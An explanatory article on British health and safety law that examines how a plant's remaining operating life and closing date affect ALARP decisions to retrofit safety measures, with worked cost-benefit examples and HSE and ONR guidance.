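# Remaining operating life and life extension in decisions to retrofit safety measures

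## What is a retrofit judgment under British safety law?

A retrofit is a safety measure added to a plant or system already in service, such as a new fire-suppression system on an old oil platform. A retrofit judgment is the decision whether the operator must add it. In Great Britain, that decision rests on employers' duty under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 2 of the Act covers employees, and section 3 covers anyone else the work might harm. As the legal column of the trade magazine SHP (2023) notes, the Act is the foundation of safety law whichever regulator enforces it. The two most relevant regulators here are the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which covers most of industry, including offshore platforms, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which covers nuclear sites.

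Engineers and regulators usually speak of reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its new staff, this means essentially the same thing as the legal phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", and only people drafting formal legal documents need to distinguish between them.

### The duty and the test

The working definition of "reasonably practicable" is older than the Act. It comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case brought by the widow of a miner killed by material falling from the side of an underground road. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not reasonably practicable (CASCAIDr's summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board*,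 2017).

In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and is excused only if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The owner must do this before the accident, according to a sentence of the judgment that Bampton (2025) quotes in a talk for the British Occupational Hygiene Society. An operator therefore has to decide based on what it can foresee, and a court should not judge the decision by what later went wrong.

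Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would normally reject a measure that costs £2 million and reduces risk by an amount worth £1 million. Under the *Edwards* test, the operator may still have to install it, because the cost must be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, not merely greater, to justify refusing. HSE describes the process as adopting measures unless they involve a grossly disproportionate sacrifice, and gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million would obviously be grossly disproportionate to spare five workers bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. Most real decisions fall somewhere between these, and HSE concedes that no simple formula settles them. The larger the initial risk, the more the cost can exceed the benefit before the operator can refuse the measure. Analysts sometimes express this margin as a multiple called the disproportion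 factor.

An operator who refuses a retrofit has to justify the refusal. Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, anyone prosecuted for breaching a duty to do what is reasonably practicable must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did. This reverses the usual burden of proof in criminal law. Hansard records that on 18 February 1975 the MP Trevor Skeet asked the government to put the burden back on the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, answering that defendants in these cases would already have considered what means were practicable, because the duty itself required them to. By the same reasoning, an operator who turns down a retrofit because the plant will soon close should have its justification, and the evidence for the closing date, ready before anyone asks.

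Only certain costs count as sacrifice. The October 2025 issue of ONR's guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, allows costs such as buying and installing the measure, training people to use it, and profit lost while the plant is shut down. If the plant was going to shut down for maintenance anyway, the operator may count only the extra days. Savings that the measure brings the operator are subtracted from the cost, as Bampton notes, so the judgment uses the net sacrifice.

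The operator's ability to pay is not part of the judgment. ONR holds every operator to the same standard whatever its size or resources, although it allows that difficulties in prioritising work can sometimes count as "time" or "trouble". This rule matters particularly near the end of a plant's life, when income is often falling. An argument that the plant no longer earns enough to pay for a measure is then easily confused with an argument that the measure would protect people for only a few more years. The law gives no weight to the first, but the second belongs in the computation because it concerns how much risk the measure would remove.

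Not everyone accepts that the threshold should be gross disproportion. In the 2011 Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum*, the test was described as an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes this remark with approval; Nail's law firm had lobbied for a change. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), an independent review commissioned by the prime minister, took up the proposal. It criticised ALARP for sometimes forcing risks ever lower for negligible benefit, and recommended asking simply what is proportionate. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government undertook to define the term in legislation for nuclear employers, after a consultation due by summer 2026, without reducing the protection of workers or the public.

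That programme is behind schedule. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had seen significant progress. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) gave the end of 2027 as the target for completing them all. HSE (2025) is also reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 and had minor changes in 2003. For now, gross disproportion remains the working test. The dispute matters to plants near closure because a lower threshold would let an operator refuse the same measure with more years of operation left.

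### How the test applies to a plant that already exists

Few operators work through the *Edwards* computation from scratch. Inspectors mostly begin with good practice, meaning the standards of risk control that HSE recognises as satisfying the law in a given kind of case. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) lists the sources of good practice: approved codes of practice, HSE's own guidance, standards from bodies such as the British Standards Institution, and sometimes an industry's unwritten but well-established practices. Good practice is less demanding than "best practice", which usually means a standard above the legal minimum.

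Good practice is also, strictly, a regulator's tool. ONR states that it has no basis in legislation and that an operator may choose another route if that route reduces the risk as far as the law requires. A more recent ONR policy, which Wangmo reports, makes the same point. A court would probably still find the regulator's view persuasive. An approved code of practice has a special status in law, because a defendant who ignored one has to show that it complied with the law in some other way.

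Under paragraph 3.4 of the guidance, HSE expects new plants to meet current good practice, and existing plants to meet it "to the extent necessary to satisfy the relevant law". Where the law says "so far as is reasonably practicable", the benchmark for both is today's standard, not the standard when the plant was built. The operator of an older plant may, however, have a defence for falling short of today's standard. ONR likewise expects operators of older facilities to compare them with modern practice, even where those standards did not exist when the facilities were built.

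Paragraphs 3.10 and 3.11 set out how to make the comparison. On a hypothetical oil platform, water sprays protect half of the processing equipment, but the current standard for new platforms calls for sprays over all of it. The operator first compares what it has with the current standard to find the gap, which it must then close so far as is reasonably practicable. To judge what is reasonably practicable, it starts from the platform as it stands today and weighs the risk that the missing sprays would remove against the cost of fitting them. That cost may be much higher than on a new platform, since there may be no room for the pipes and the work may mean stopping production.

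Even if the operator shows that the full system would be grossly disproportionate, HSE warns that there may still be ways to reduce the risk "by partial solutions, alternative measures etc." For example, sprays over only the module where a fire would be worst might cost a fifth as much and remove half the risk. Moving workers' cabins away from the equipment might reduce the risk more than either. Each option needs its own calculation, so a successful argument against the full system does not excuse the operator from a cheaper option.

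An operator may have to revisit a retrofit judgment. When a standards body tightens a code, HSE expects the operator to examine whether the plant can meet the new version. New knowledge about a hazard can also reopen the question. Operators do not have to make every possible improvement. HSE lists the belief that they do among the common fallacies about ALARP, and accepts that bringing older plant up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable. But the operator still has to reconsider the question, and each time it does, the plant is older and, if the closing date has not changed, has less operating life left.

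Where a single accident at a plant could kill many people, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operating practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. An argument based on a plant's short remaining life is partly about probability, because it relies on an accident being less likely in five years than in twenty. Inspectors ought therefore to be more cautious about this argument on a platform than in a small workshop, though this is not explicit in the guidance.

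### Four ways to describe how long a plant will last

In this example, the platform was designed to operate for 25 years. It is now in year 28, and its owner has announced that it will close in year 33.

The platform's 25-year design life ended three years ago. Designers use the design life to work out, for example, how much corrosion and metal fatigue the structure has to withstand. The original calculations therefore no longer cover the steel, and the owner has already made a life extension, which is a decision to operate beyond the period first planned. Passing the design life does not make the platform suddenly unsafe, or oblige anyone to close it.

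The declared closing date is year 33. It is an announcement, and the owner can make another one.

The remaining life is how long the platform is expected to keep operating from the date of the decision. If the announcement is a fair forecast, that is five years. But if the owner's own budget includes oil sales up to year 38, the remaining life is nearer ten years. A retrofit judgment should use the expected life rather than the announced one, because the new sprays will protect people for as long as the platform actually runs.

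A closing date is binding if the operator cannot postpone it by its own decision. As described so far, this platform has no such date. It would have one if a statute required it to stop in year 33 and nobody had the power to grant more time. A date that depends on the price of oil or a board decision is not binding, even if the owner sincerely intends to keep to it.

Age and remaining life affect the benefit of a retrofit in different ways, though old plants are often close to closing. The benefit depends on how much risk the retrofit removes in each year of operation and on how many years the plant will keep operating. Age mainly affects the yearly reduction. ONR warns that ageing facilities may have eroded safety margins and more residual risk than newer ones built to modern standards. If 28 years of salt water have thinned the platform's pipes, a gas leak is more likely than it was in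 year 3, so a system that puts out the resulting fire removes more risk each year. Remaining life sets the number of years. Sprays fitted now would reduce risk for five years, compared with three decades if they had been fitted in year 3.

On this platform the two facts support opposite decisions, and which outweighs the other depends on the numbers. But the two don't always occur together. A platform in year 8 whose oil has run out early may have five years left and hardly any corrosion, which makes the case for refusing a retrofit about as strong as it gets. A platform in year 28 with permission and enough oil for another fifteen years has both worn pipes and a long future, so its operator would find a refusal much harder to defend. A plant's age is not in itself a reason to leave the measure out, though it can be if age makes the measure more expensive to fit.

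ONR expects operators to consider both a facility's age and its future use when they decide what is practicable. Age is on record, and inspectors can measure the thickness of a pipe, but future use has to be forecast. The *Edwards* computation is made before any accident, so it has to rely on that forecast, which usually comes from the company that would save money if the facility were expected to close soon. If the owner refuses sprays in year 28, expecting five more years of production, and the platform is still producing in year 40, the people on board will have gone without the sprays for twelve years instead of five. This raises the question of how much weight an expected closing date should carry.

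## How does a short remaining life change the sum?

How much weight an expected closing date should carry is partly a matter of arithmetic. A safety measure protects people only while the plant runs, so analysts multiply one year's protection by the number of years:

*benefit = annual risk reduction × value of the harm avoided × years of protection*

The annual risk reduction is how much the safety measure lowers the probability of the accident in any one year. The value of the harm avoided is the amount of money analysts assign to the deaths and injuries the accident would cause. For deaths they use the value of preventing a fatality, the sum assigned to a risk reduction expected to prevent one death. The years of protection are, to begin with, the plant's remaining life.

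Rushton (2006), an HSE inspector, worked through a small case for pipeline operators in *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis*. A hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing two people, and the plant will run for 20 years. Eliminating the hazard prevents 0.004 deaths on average, which is worth about £5,000 at £1.3 million per death. The operator may refuse a measure only if its cost exceeds the benefit multiplied by the disproportion factor, so with a factor of 10 the limit is about £50,000. With five years left instead of 20, the limit would be a quarter of that.

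Setting the cost equal to the ceiling and solving for the number of years gives the break-even remaining life:

*break-even life = cost of the measure ÷ (disproportion factor × annual benefit)*

The operator has to fit a measure if the plant will run for longer than its break-even time, but the arithmetic supports refusing it if the plant will close sooner. In Rushton's case the annual benefit is £260, so at a factor of 10 a measure costing £20,000 breaks even at 7.7 years.

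### HSE's explosion example

HSE gives a worked example of how much a company could reasonably spend to eliminate the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant. The example is in the *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's checklist on the website of the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA). The explosion could kill 20 people and cause 40 major and 200 minor injuries. It has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, and the plant has an estimated life of 25 years.

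The draft values a death at £1.25 million, a major injury at £140,000 and a minor one at £11,000. A 1 in 100,000 chance each year of twenty deaths comes to £250 a year. The major injuries add £56 and the minor ones £22, for a total of £328 a year, or £8,200 over 25 years. HSE thought a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely, and concluded that it might be reasonably practicable to spend about £82,000.

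Those are 2003 values and, according to the draft, need confirming. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, values a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial, such as lost output. An injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more is valued at £45,600, and a less serious one at £1,300. With these figures, the annual benefit rises from £328 to £474. The injury values are averages over all workplace injuries and are probably too low for people caught in an explosion, but deaths account for most of the total, so keeping the draft's higher injury values would only raise it to £531.

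| Years of protection | Benefit, 2003 values | Ceiling at a factor of 10, 2003 values | Benefit, 2025 prices | Ceiling at a factor of 10, 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | £8,200 | £82,000 | £11,800 | £118,400 |
| 10 | £3,280 | £32,800 | £4,740 | £47,400 |
| 5 | £1,640 | £16,400 | £2,370 | £23,700 |
| 1 | £328 | £3,280 | £474 | £4,740 |

The ceiling on spending falls in direct proportion to the plant's remaining years, even though the people nearby face the same chance of an explosion each year whether it closes in one year or in 25.

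Using out-of-date values can reverse a decision near the end of a plant's life. A measure costing £20,000 breaks even at 6.1 years on the 2003 values and at 4.2 years on the current ones, so an operator whose plant has five years left could refuse it only by using the 2003 values.

### Why discounting matters little over short lives

Analysts usually give less weight to costs and benefits that arrive later, a practice called discounting. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis use the Treasury's recommended discount rate of 3.5% a year. But because people value safety more as their living standards rise, HSE also increases the value of preventing a fatality by about 2% a year, in line with forecast growth in income per person. This leaves an effective discount rate of 1.5% for safety benefits.

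At a discount rate of 1.5%, 25 years of equal annual benefits are worth 20.7 years' benefit today, and five years are worth 4.8, if each year's benefit is counted at the end of that year. In the explosion example, discounting cuts the 25-year ceiling by 17%, from £118,400 to £98,100, but the five-year ceiling by only 4%, from £23,700 to £22,700. Even at the full 3.5%, five years of benefits are worth 4.5 years' benefit today. The discount rate is therefore rarely worth disputing when a plant is about to close.

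Discounting also slightly weakens the argument from a short remaining life, because a plant that closes early loses its most distant years of protection, whose value discounting has already reduced. Closing after five years instead of 25 removes 80% of the undiscounted benefit and 77% of the discounted benefit.

The choice of discount rate matters much more over long periods. The UKOPA checklist treats periods above 50 years as problematic, and advises caution if a measure looks unjustified because of the length of the period. ONR typically rejects arguments for delaying a nuclear plant's decommissioning if they rest on discounted future costs.

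### What the simple sum leaves out

The formula assumes that protection starts today, costs nothing to run and removes the same risk every year. Each of these assumptions is usually wrong, and the resulting errors are largest when few years remain. The examples below use the explosion plant with five years left, the 2025 values, a factor of 10 and a measure costing £20,000, which breaks even at 4.2 years.

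The time taken to install a measure shortens the period in which it protects people. If the company needs 18 months to design, order and fit the equipment, people get three and a half years of protection instead of five. That is below the break-even life, so the calculation would justify refusing the measure. An operator therefore strengthens its case by delaying the decision, and an inspector would do well to ask when the operator first knew about the measure. ONR notes that a simple option can sometimes be installed quickly to give an early benefit while a fuller one follows. On the explosion plant, a partial measure that cost £4,000 and removed half the risk would break even in 1.7 years, so the operator would still have to fit it.

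Installing a safety measure can also endanger the workers who do it. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular from its Hazardous Installations Directorate, tells inspectors to subtract from a measure's benefit any risk it transfers to other people, as far as the operator controls that risk. Its example is a site that replaces a bulk tank with drums, which makes the neighbours safer but exposes the workers who change the drums. Unlike the risk from changing drums, installation risk occurs only once, so it doesn't shrink when the plant closes early. Suppose fitting the equipment carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one worker. That risk is worth £226, or about half a year of the protection. Deducting it would hardly matter over 25 years, but would cancel almost the whole benefit on a plant with six months left.

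Unlike the cost of buying equipment, running costs stop when the plant closes. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide for pipeline operators, illustrates the difference with two fictional cases. An operator can lay 100 metres of protective slabs over a suburban pipeline for £125,000, or pay £2,700 a year for extra patrols. UKOPA divides the capital cost by the pipeline's expected future life, which it takes as 40 years in the absence of better information. It then divides the cost of each death prevented by £2.5 million, the value it uses for preventing a fatality. The result is 3.4 for the slabs and 4.1 for the patrols. Both are well below UKOPA's recommended factor of 10, so the operator has to do more than it does now.

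If the same pipeline had only ten years left, the slabs would come out at 13.7 and the operator could refuse them. Their break-even life is just under 14 years. The patrols would still come out at 4.1, since each year's cost buys that year's protection, and they achieve nearly three-quarters of what the slabs would. A short remaining life is thus an argument against large purchases, and hardly an argument at all against extra inspections, lower operating pressures or more staff. Many measures have both kinds of cost, in which case the break-even life is

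*purchase cost ÷ (disproportion factor × annual benefit − annual running cost)*

For the explosion plant, maintenance of £1,000 a year would lengthen the break-even life from 4.2 to 5.4 years. Discounting slightly favours measures with running costs, because costs are discounted at 3.5% a year and safety benefits at only 1.5%. It would lower the figure for the patrols from 4.1 to about 3.3 over 25 years, and to 3.9 over five years.

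Equipment that outlasts the plant should count for less than its purchase price. In the UKOPA checklist, "sacrifice" means a cost that the operator cannot recover. If the company could move a £20,000 fire pump to another site, or sell it for £8,000 at closure, the sacrifice is £12,000 and the break-even life drops to two and a half years. Hiring the pump would replace most of the purchase price with a running cost. An operator that cites a short remaining life should therefore show that it has looked into hiring and resale.

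If an oil platform stops for two weeks so that fitters can work, the oil stays in the ground and the company sells it later. Under the checklist, the operator may therefore count only the interest on the delayed income and some extra operating costs as lost production. This applies where the plant's life depends on how much it produces. Where a plant must close on a fixed date, the two weeks of output are lost permanently, so a firm closing date can raise the cost of a measure as well as reduce its benefit. Under the checklist, an operator who gives lost production as a strong reason for refusing a measure should show that doing the work during planned downtime would not change the decision.

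Correcting the last omission strengthens the case for fitting the measure. The simple sum uses the same accident frequency every year, but corrosion and wear can raise it. Suppose the chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 in the first of the five remaining years and then grows by 20% a year, roughly doubling by the fifth. The five years then carry as much risk as 7.4 years at the original rate. The ceiling rises from £23,700 to £35,200, and the £20,000 measure breaks even after 3.3 years instead of 4.2.

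Only extreme deterioration would fully cancel the effect of a short remaining life. The accident frequency would have to grow by about 87% a year for five years of operation to justify as much spending as 25 years at the original frequency. But if the plant is already worn, an operator that uses an accident frequency assessed when the plant was new will understate the benefit from the first year on.

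### Which disproportion factor?

The break-even life depends as much on the disproportion factor as on the accident frequency, yet no court has fixed the factor, and HSE leaves it to judgement in each case. The figures regulators quote most come from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to ONR's guide, John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk is low and about 10 where it is high.

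HSE's circular on ALARP decisions (SPC/Permissioning/39) ties the factor to the level of risk. The factor should be at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for a risk low enough to be broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary where a risk becomes unacceptable. Inspectors use professional judgement between those two points. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, for sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, also raises the factor from 1 to a suggested 10, but states that how it rises is still unclear. Rushton told operators that the factor was rarely above about 30.

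The table applies these factors to the £20,000 measure on the explosion plant.

| Source | Situation | Factor | Break-even life |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONR, from Sizewell B | Workers | Up to 3 | 14.1 years or more |
| ONR, from Sizewell B | Public, low risk | About 2 | 21.1 years |
| ONR, from Sizewell B | Public, high risk | About 10 | 4.2 years |
| HSE, SPC/Permissioning/39 | Close to broadly acceptable | At least 1, possibly 2 | At most 42.2 or 21.1 years |
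| HSE, SPC/Permissioning/39 | Boundary of unacceptable | At least 10 | 4.2 years or less |
| UKOPA | Pipelines | 10 | 4.2 years |

The operator of a plant with ten years left would have to fit the measure at a factor of 10 but could refuse it at a factor of 3. An operator that wants to rely on a short life also has a strong interest in arguing for a low factor, and under the UKOPA checklist it must justify a figure below 10 in the explosion example. The rule is firmer in the Republic of Ireland where, according to UKOPA's guide, the utilities regulator insists on a factor of at least 2 and wants a robust justification for anything below 10.

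A short remaining life does not itself lower the factor. Regulators set the factor by the level of risk, and they measure individual risk per year. HSE's upper limits, which UKOPA's guide reproduces, are a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. If a worker's annual risk is just below the 1 in 1,000 limit, it stays there even if the plant will close within a year, so the factor stays near 10 although few years of benefit remain. If the plant's condition is deteriorating, the factor should rise along with the annual benefit.

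HSE now marks both circulars as withdrawn and names no replacement on either page. It is still reviewing the guidelines but says it does not intend to change the principles of its framework for deciding which risks are tolerable. ONR still quotes the Sizewell B figures and follows HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, and UKOPA's January 2026 guide still cites the withdrawn COMAH circular. The old factors therefore remain in use, but no current HSE document endorses those in SPC/Permissioning/39.

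### Why the sum cannot settle the matter alone

Neither regulator accepts a cost-benefit analysis as an operator's whole case. ONR regards the judgement as primarily qualitative and does not expect a cost-benefit analysis for most decisions. The UKOPA checklist says that an analysis cannot override a statutory duty, or justify an intolerable risk or evidently poor engineering. An operator also cannot use one to reject good practice unless its alternative is unequivocally at least as effective.

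The rule about good practice is hard to reconcile with HSE's leniency towards older plants that fall short of modern standards, because SPC/Permissioning/39 gives grossly disproportionate cost as one of the grounds for that leniency. Presumably an operator may use the sum to support such an argument but must base the argument on the site itself: the obstacles to the measure, the protection people already have, and the other measures that could protect them.

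HSE has good reason to be wary of deciding by cost-benefit analysis alone. Rushton estimated that it supports perhaps one in ten plausible proposals for reducing risk. If operators could use it by itself to override good practice, they could justify dropping many established protections, and more of them each year as closure approached. For the explosion plant with five years left, the calculation would justify spending no more than £23,700 to eliminate an accident that would kill 20 people. It also gives one accident that kills 20 the same weight as 20 separate deaths, whereas HSE's circular gives extra weight to hazards such as a major explosion in a built-up area.

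The inputs are also uncertain. HSE's circular warns that an estimated accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The checklist says that some inputs may be out by a factor of three, so a ratio of cost to benefit that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than three times is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure, unless the analyst has already used the most cautious value. On the explosion plant with five years left, the measure would therefore have to cost about £71,000, three times the calculated ceiling, for a refusal to be convincing. Where the uncertainty is large, the circular tells inspectors to expect the operator to adopt measures that seem reasonable at first sight.

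HSE wants operators to vary their main assumptions and check whether the conclusion changes, and remaining life should be one of those assumptions. In another of UKOPA's fictional cases, the cost of laying slabs over a rural pipeline is 10.1 times the benefit if the pipeline has 40 years left, just above the recommended factor. With 41 years left, the ratio would be 9.9, just below it. UKOPA calls the result borderline and advises the operator to check that its assumptions are cautious.

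The same test can matter far more when a plant's closing date is uncertain. If the explosion plant has a 60% chance of closing in five years and a 40% chance of running for 15, its expected remaining life is nine years. That raises the ceiling from £23,700, based on the announced date alone, to £42,600. An operator can estimate those chances honestly and still be wrong. But unlike with the accident frequency, the operator can often choose to change the closing date, keeping the plant running after it has refused the measure.

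## When will a regulator accept a short remaining life as a reason?

ONR sets conditions for relying on a short remaining life in Appendix 2 of *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, its guide for inspectors, under the heading "Residual facility life":

- The remaining life is short compared with the design life.
- The operator keeps monitoring and reviewing the plant.
- The operator updates its ALARP demonstration using current data and standards.
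- The risk stays below the level that ONR treats as unacceptable.
- The end of life is "irrevocably fixed", typically no more than ten years ahead.

Even when an operator meets all five, ONR says only that it "may" accept the argument. The argument also covers only improvements that the operator has not yet made, so it does not let an operator remove protection that people already have. HSE took a similar position in its withdrawn circular on major-hazard sites, where it called any relaxation of existing controls exceptional. It gave the examples of a substance that turns out to be far less toxic than people thought and a significant fall in the number of people at risk, but did not mention approaching closure.

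### Conditions on the plant and the evidence

Because remaining life is compared with design life, an operator cannot call a large part of a plant's intended life short. Ten years is a sixth of the design life of a 60-year reactor, but five-sixths of that of a 12-year waste store. ONR gives no fraction, so inspectors must judge what counts as short. It is also unclear which design life they should use. Under the definition ONR uses, both a facility and its components can have design lives, and a building designed for 50 years may contain pumps designed for 15. The facility's design life is presumably the right one, since a new safety measure protects people for as long as the facility runs.

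Monitoring and review are a safeguard because a refusal that is right when the operator makes it may be wrong three years later. Suppose an operator with eight years left decides against a new cooling system because inspectors have found the existing pipes sound. If the pipes then corrode faster than expected, the new system would remove more risk each year than the operator assumed, and the refusal may no longer be justified. ONR does not specify what sort of finding should reopen a decision, but an operator could name one in advance, such as pipe thickness below a set minimum.

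The most thorough check is the periodic safety review. Licence Condition 15 of the standard nuclear site licence requires operators to arrange these reviews. According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft of the principles that inspectors use to assess safety cases, a review covers all important aspects of safety, including the plant itself, the safety analysis, radioactive waste, management, safety culture and lessons from incidents elsewhere. Reviewers check whether safety equipment still does its job, particularly if it is wearing faster than its designers assumed. They also reconsider the designers' assumptions about outside hazards, which climate change may have made more severe, and judge whether the plant has enough safety margin left for future operation.

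Retrofit judgments often arise from reviews, because ONR expects operators reviewing older facilities to compare them with modern good practice. If the plant is still running at the next review, the operator has to make the comparison again. A refusal to retrofit based on remaining life should therefore come up for scrutiny at regular intervals.

Because the ALARP demonstration must be updated, an operator cannot combine a new closing date with an old safety case. Out-of-date values can reverse the result, as the explosion example showed, and so can out-of-date accident frequencies. ONR does not define how recent the data must be, but in its draft principles it expects operators to update a safety case after incidents, inspection results, new research, ageing of the plant or changes in its surroundings.

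### The ceiling of unacceptable risk

ONR sets a basic safety level, the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, for each of several kinds of risk. In the draft principles, the level for any one person, on or off the site, is a 1 in 10,000 risk a year of dying in a radiation accident. The level for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year for the whole site.

These are limits on the risk in each year, so a short remaining life does not help an operator meet them. If someone has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of dying in an accident at a nearby plant that will close in two years, their total risk is about 1 in 2,500. For someone near a plant that will run for another 25 years, an annual risk of 1 in 20,000 adds up to about 1 in 800. The plant that is about to close poses less risk overall, but ONR would treat its risk as unacceptable and the other plant's as tolerable.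 One advantage of limiting the annual risk is that the decision does not depend on the closing date when a wrong forecast would be most dangerous.

In the draft, ONR also tells inspectors that a justification should not rely solely on averaging risk over a longer period. An operator could not, for example, avoid the limit just by averaging five dangerous years with thirty safe ones.

The ceiling has exceptions. If ONR judges a risk intolerable, it expects the operator to stop running the facility "unless there is no safer alternative". A store of radioactive waste, for example, cannot be switched off, and moving the waste could be more dangerous than leaving it where it is. The draft principles also allow for older installations that exceed a basic safety level, but such a plant should continue only if the operator can show that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further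 in the short term. Inspectors should then ask for a plan to reduce the risk as soon as is reasonably practicable, and consider shutting the plant down if the operator has none.

A plant may have to close even if its operator complies with the ALARP duty. ONR points out that a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be unacceptable. An operator might therefore prove that an upgrade would be grossly disproportionate, but still have to close the plant early because it is too dangerous without the upgrade.

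### Who can fix a closing date?

ONR does not explain who can fix an end of life irrevocably. As with the oil platform, a board's announcement should not count. A contract to sell the site would be firmer, but the parties could renegotiate it. On a literal reading, even an Act of Parliament would fail the condition, because Parliament can amend the Act. The most sensible reading is probably that the date must bind the operator, as some dates in statutes and permits do.

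ONR may itself be able to set the date when operation must end. The draft principles explain that the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 allows it to attach conditions to a site licence in the interests of safety. A condition setting an end date would take the decision away from the operator, although ONR could presumably change the condition later. ONR does not discuss using the power in this way.

A physical limit is a less reliable guide to a plant's closing date than it looks. A plant with an irreplaceable part that is wearing out will have to close at some point, but engineers may later find that the part can last longer than they thought, which would delay the closure.

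Pressure to postpone can also come from outside the company, for example from a government that is short of electricity and wants an old reactor to keep running. ONR believes it has no lawful authority to weigh factors such as "keeping the lights on" when it makes regulatory decisions. It would therefore not accept a power shortage as an excuse for a missing upgrade, but the operator could still decide to stay open because of the shortage.

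ONR gives no reason for the figure of ten years. It shortened the guide in issue 12.2, the version before the current one, and recorded that the changes did not affect the meaning. The figure may come from the timing of periodic safety reviews, which nuclear operators usually carry out about every ten years, though this is a guess. A plant that closes within ten years of one review does not reach the next, so its operator asks ONR to accept the gap only once. Because the guide says "typically", inspectors can also accept a longer period or insist on a shorter one.

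Even when an operator meets the conditions, the cost must still be grossly disproportionate. The table shows both tests for the £20,000 measure from the explosion example, assuming that the plant is nuclear and its operator has met ONR's other conditions. The measure breaks even at 4.2 years of remaining life with a disproportion factor of 10, and at 14.1 years with a factor of 3.

| Years left | Closing date | Disproportion factor | Result of the calculation | Does the date meet ONR's condition? |
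|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Irrevocable | 10 | Supports refusal | Yes |
| 3 | Announced only | 10 | Supports refusal | No |
| 8 | Irrevocable | 10 | Operator must fit the measure | Yes |
| 12 | Irrevocable | 3 | Supports refusal | Not normally |

Only the operator in the top row has a good case for refusing. When the closure date fails ONR's condition, the operator still needs a number of years for the calculation, and the guide does not give one. The operator could use the plant's expected life, allowing for the chance of a later closure, or assume that the plant will run for as long as its physical condition permits, and this choice could decide whether it has to fit the measure.

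### Time at risk and the 2026 draft

ONR treats residual facility life as a form of "time at risk", its term for a period when the risk is higher than normal. The same appendix covers temporary increases in risk while a plant is operating, such as when workers disconnect a safety system for maintenance, and increases during decommissioning. In each case, ONR considers whether a short-term increase in risk is worth accepting for a longer-term gain in safety.

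A short remaining life is a weaker reason for tolerating risk than maintenance or decommissioning. Maintenance makes the plant safer once it is finished, and decommissioning eventually removes the hazard. Running an old plant for five more years without an upgrade produces electricity or income but does not make it safer. The operator is therefore asking for the tolerance that ONR gives to repairs without offering the safety gain that justifies it. This may be why ONR attaches so many conditions. Even for temporary increases in risk during operation, ONR does not generally accept a justification based solely on their short duration.

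Principle NT.3 of the safety assessment principles now in force covers time at risk, and the guide refers inspectors to it. The corresponding principle in the 2026 draft, RF.2, lists residual facility life among the situations that can involve heightened risk. ONR again rules out short duration as the sole argument, but a limit on duration, "for example, by a definitive shutdown date", may form part of a broader and balanced justification.

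This is looser than the guide. The draft principle has no ten-year figure, and a "definitive" date, which might include a firm public announcement, sounds easier to achieve than an irrevocable one. The draft also allows risk to exceed the annual levels for a limited period if the operator properly assesses and justifies it, whereas the guide says a plant near the end of its life should stay below them. If ONR adopts the draft as it stands, inspectors will have to decide how to apply the two documents together. The guide is not due for review until January 2029.

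The draft is more demanding in another respect. ONR tells inspectors to be cautious where an operator "repeatedly extends the period" because it has failed to finish the work that would return the risk to normal. Strictly, this describes a late repair, whereas an operator that postpones a plant's closure has decided not to do any such work. But in both cases people face a higher risk for longer than the operator said they would, so an inspector could reasonably apply the warning to both.

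### Does the law support the argument?

English courts have long accepted that a very short exposure can excuse a missing safeguard. In the 1938 House of Lords case *Coltness Iron Co v Sharp*, a mine operator had left dangerous machinery unguarded during a repair. Lord Atkin could not accept that preventing the breach had been reasonably practicable, because the machinery was exposed "for only a few minutes", the necessary repair could not be done any other way, and nobody except the engineer was likely to come near. Lord Macmillan added that the engineer had to watch the gears during a test run, which would have been impossible with the guard in place.

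In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), the House of Lords later considered a mine roof that fell because of a slickenside, a smooth natural break in the rock. The roof was tested by tapping but not propped, according to ICLR's *Marshall v Gotham Co. Ld* (1954). SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* records that three of the judges preferred *Coltness* as a guide to "reasonably practicable", and that none used the phrase "gross disproportion". Lord Justice Asquith had not used that test to decide *Edwards* either, because he had too little evidence about the risk and the sacrifice.

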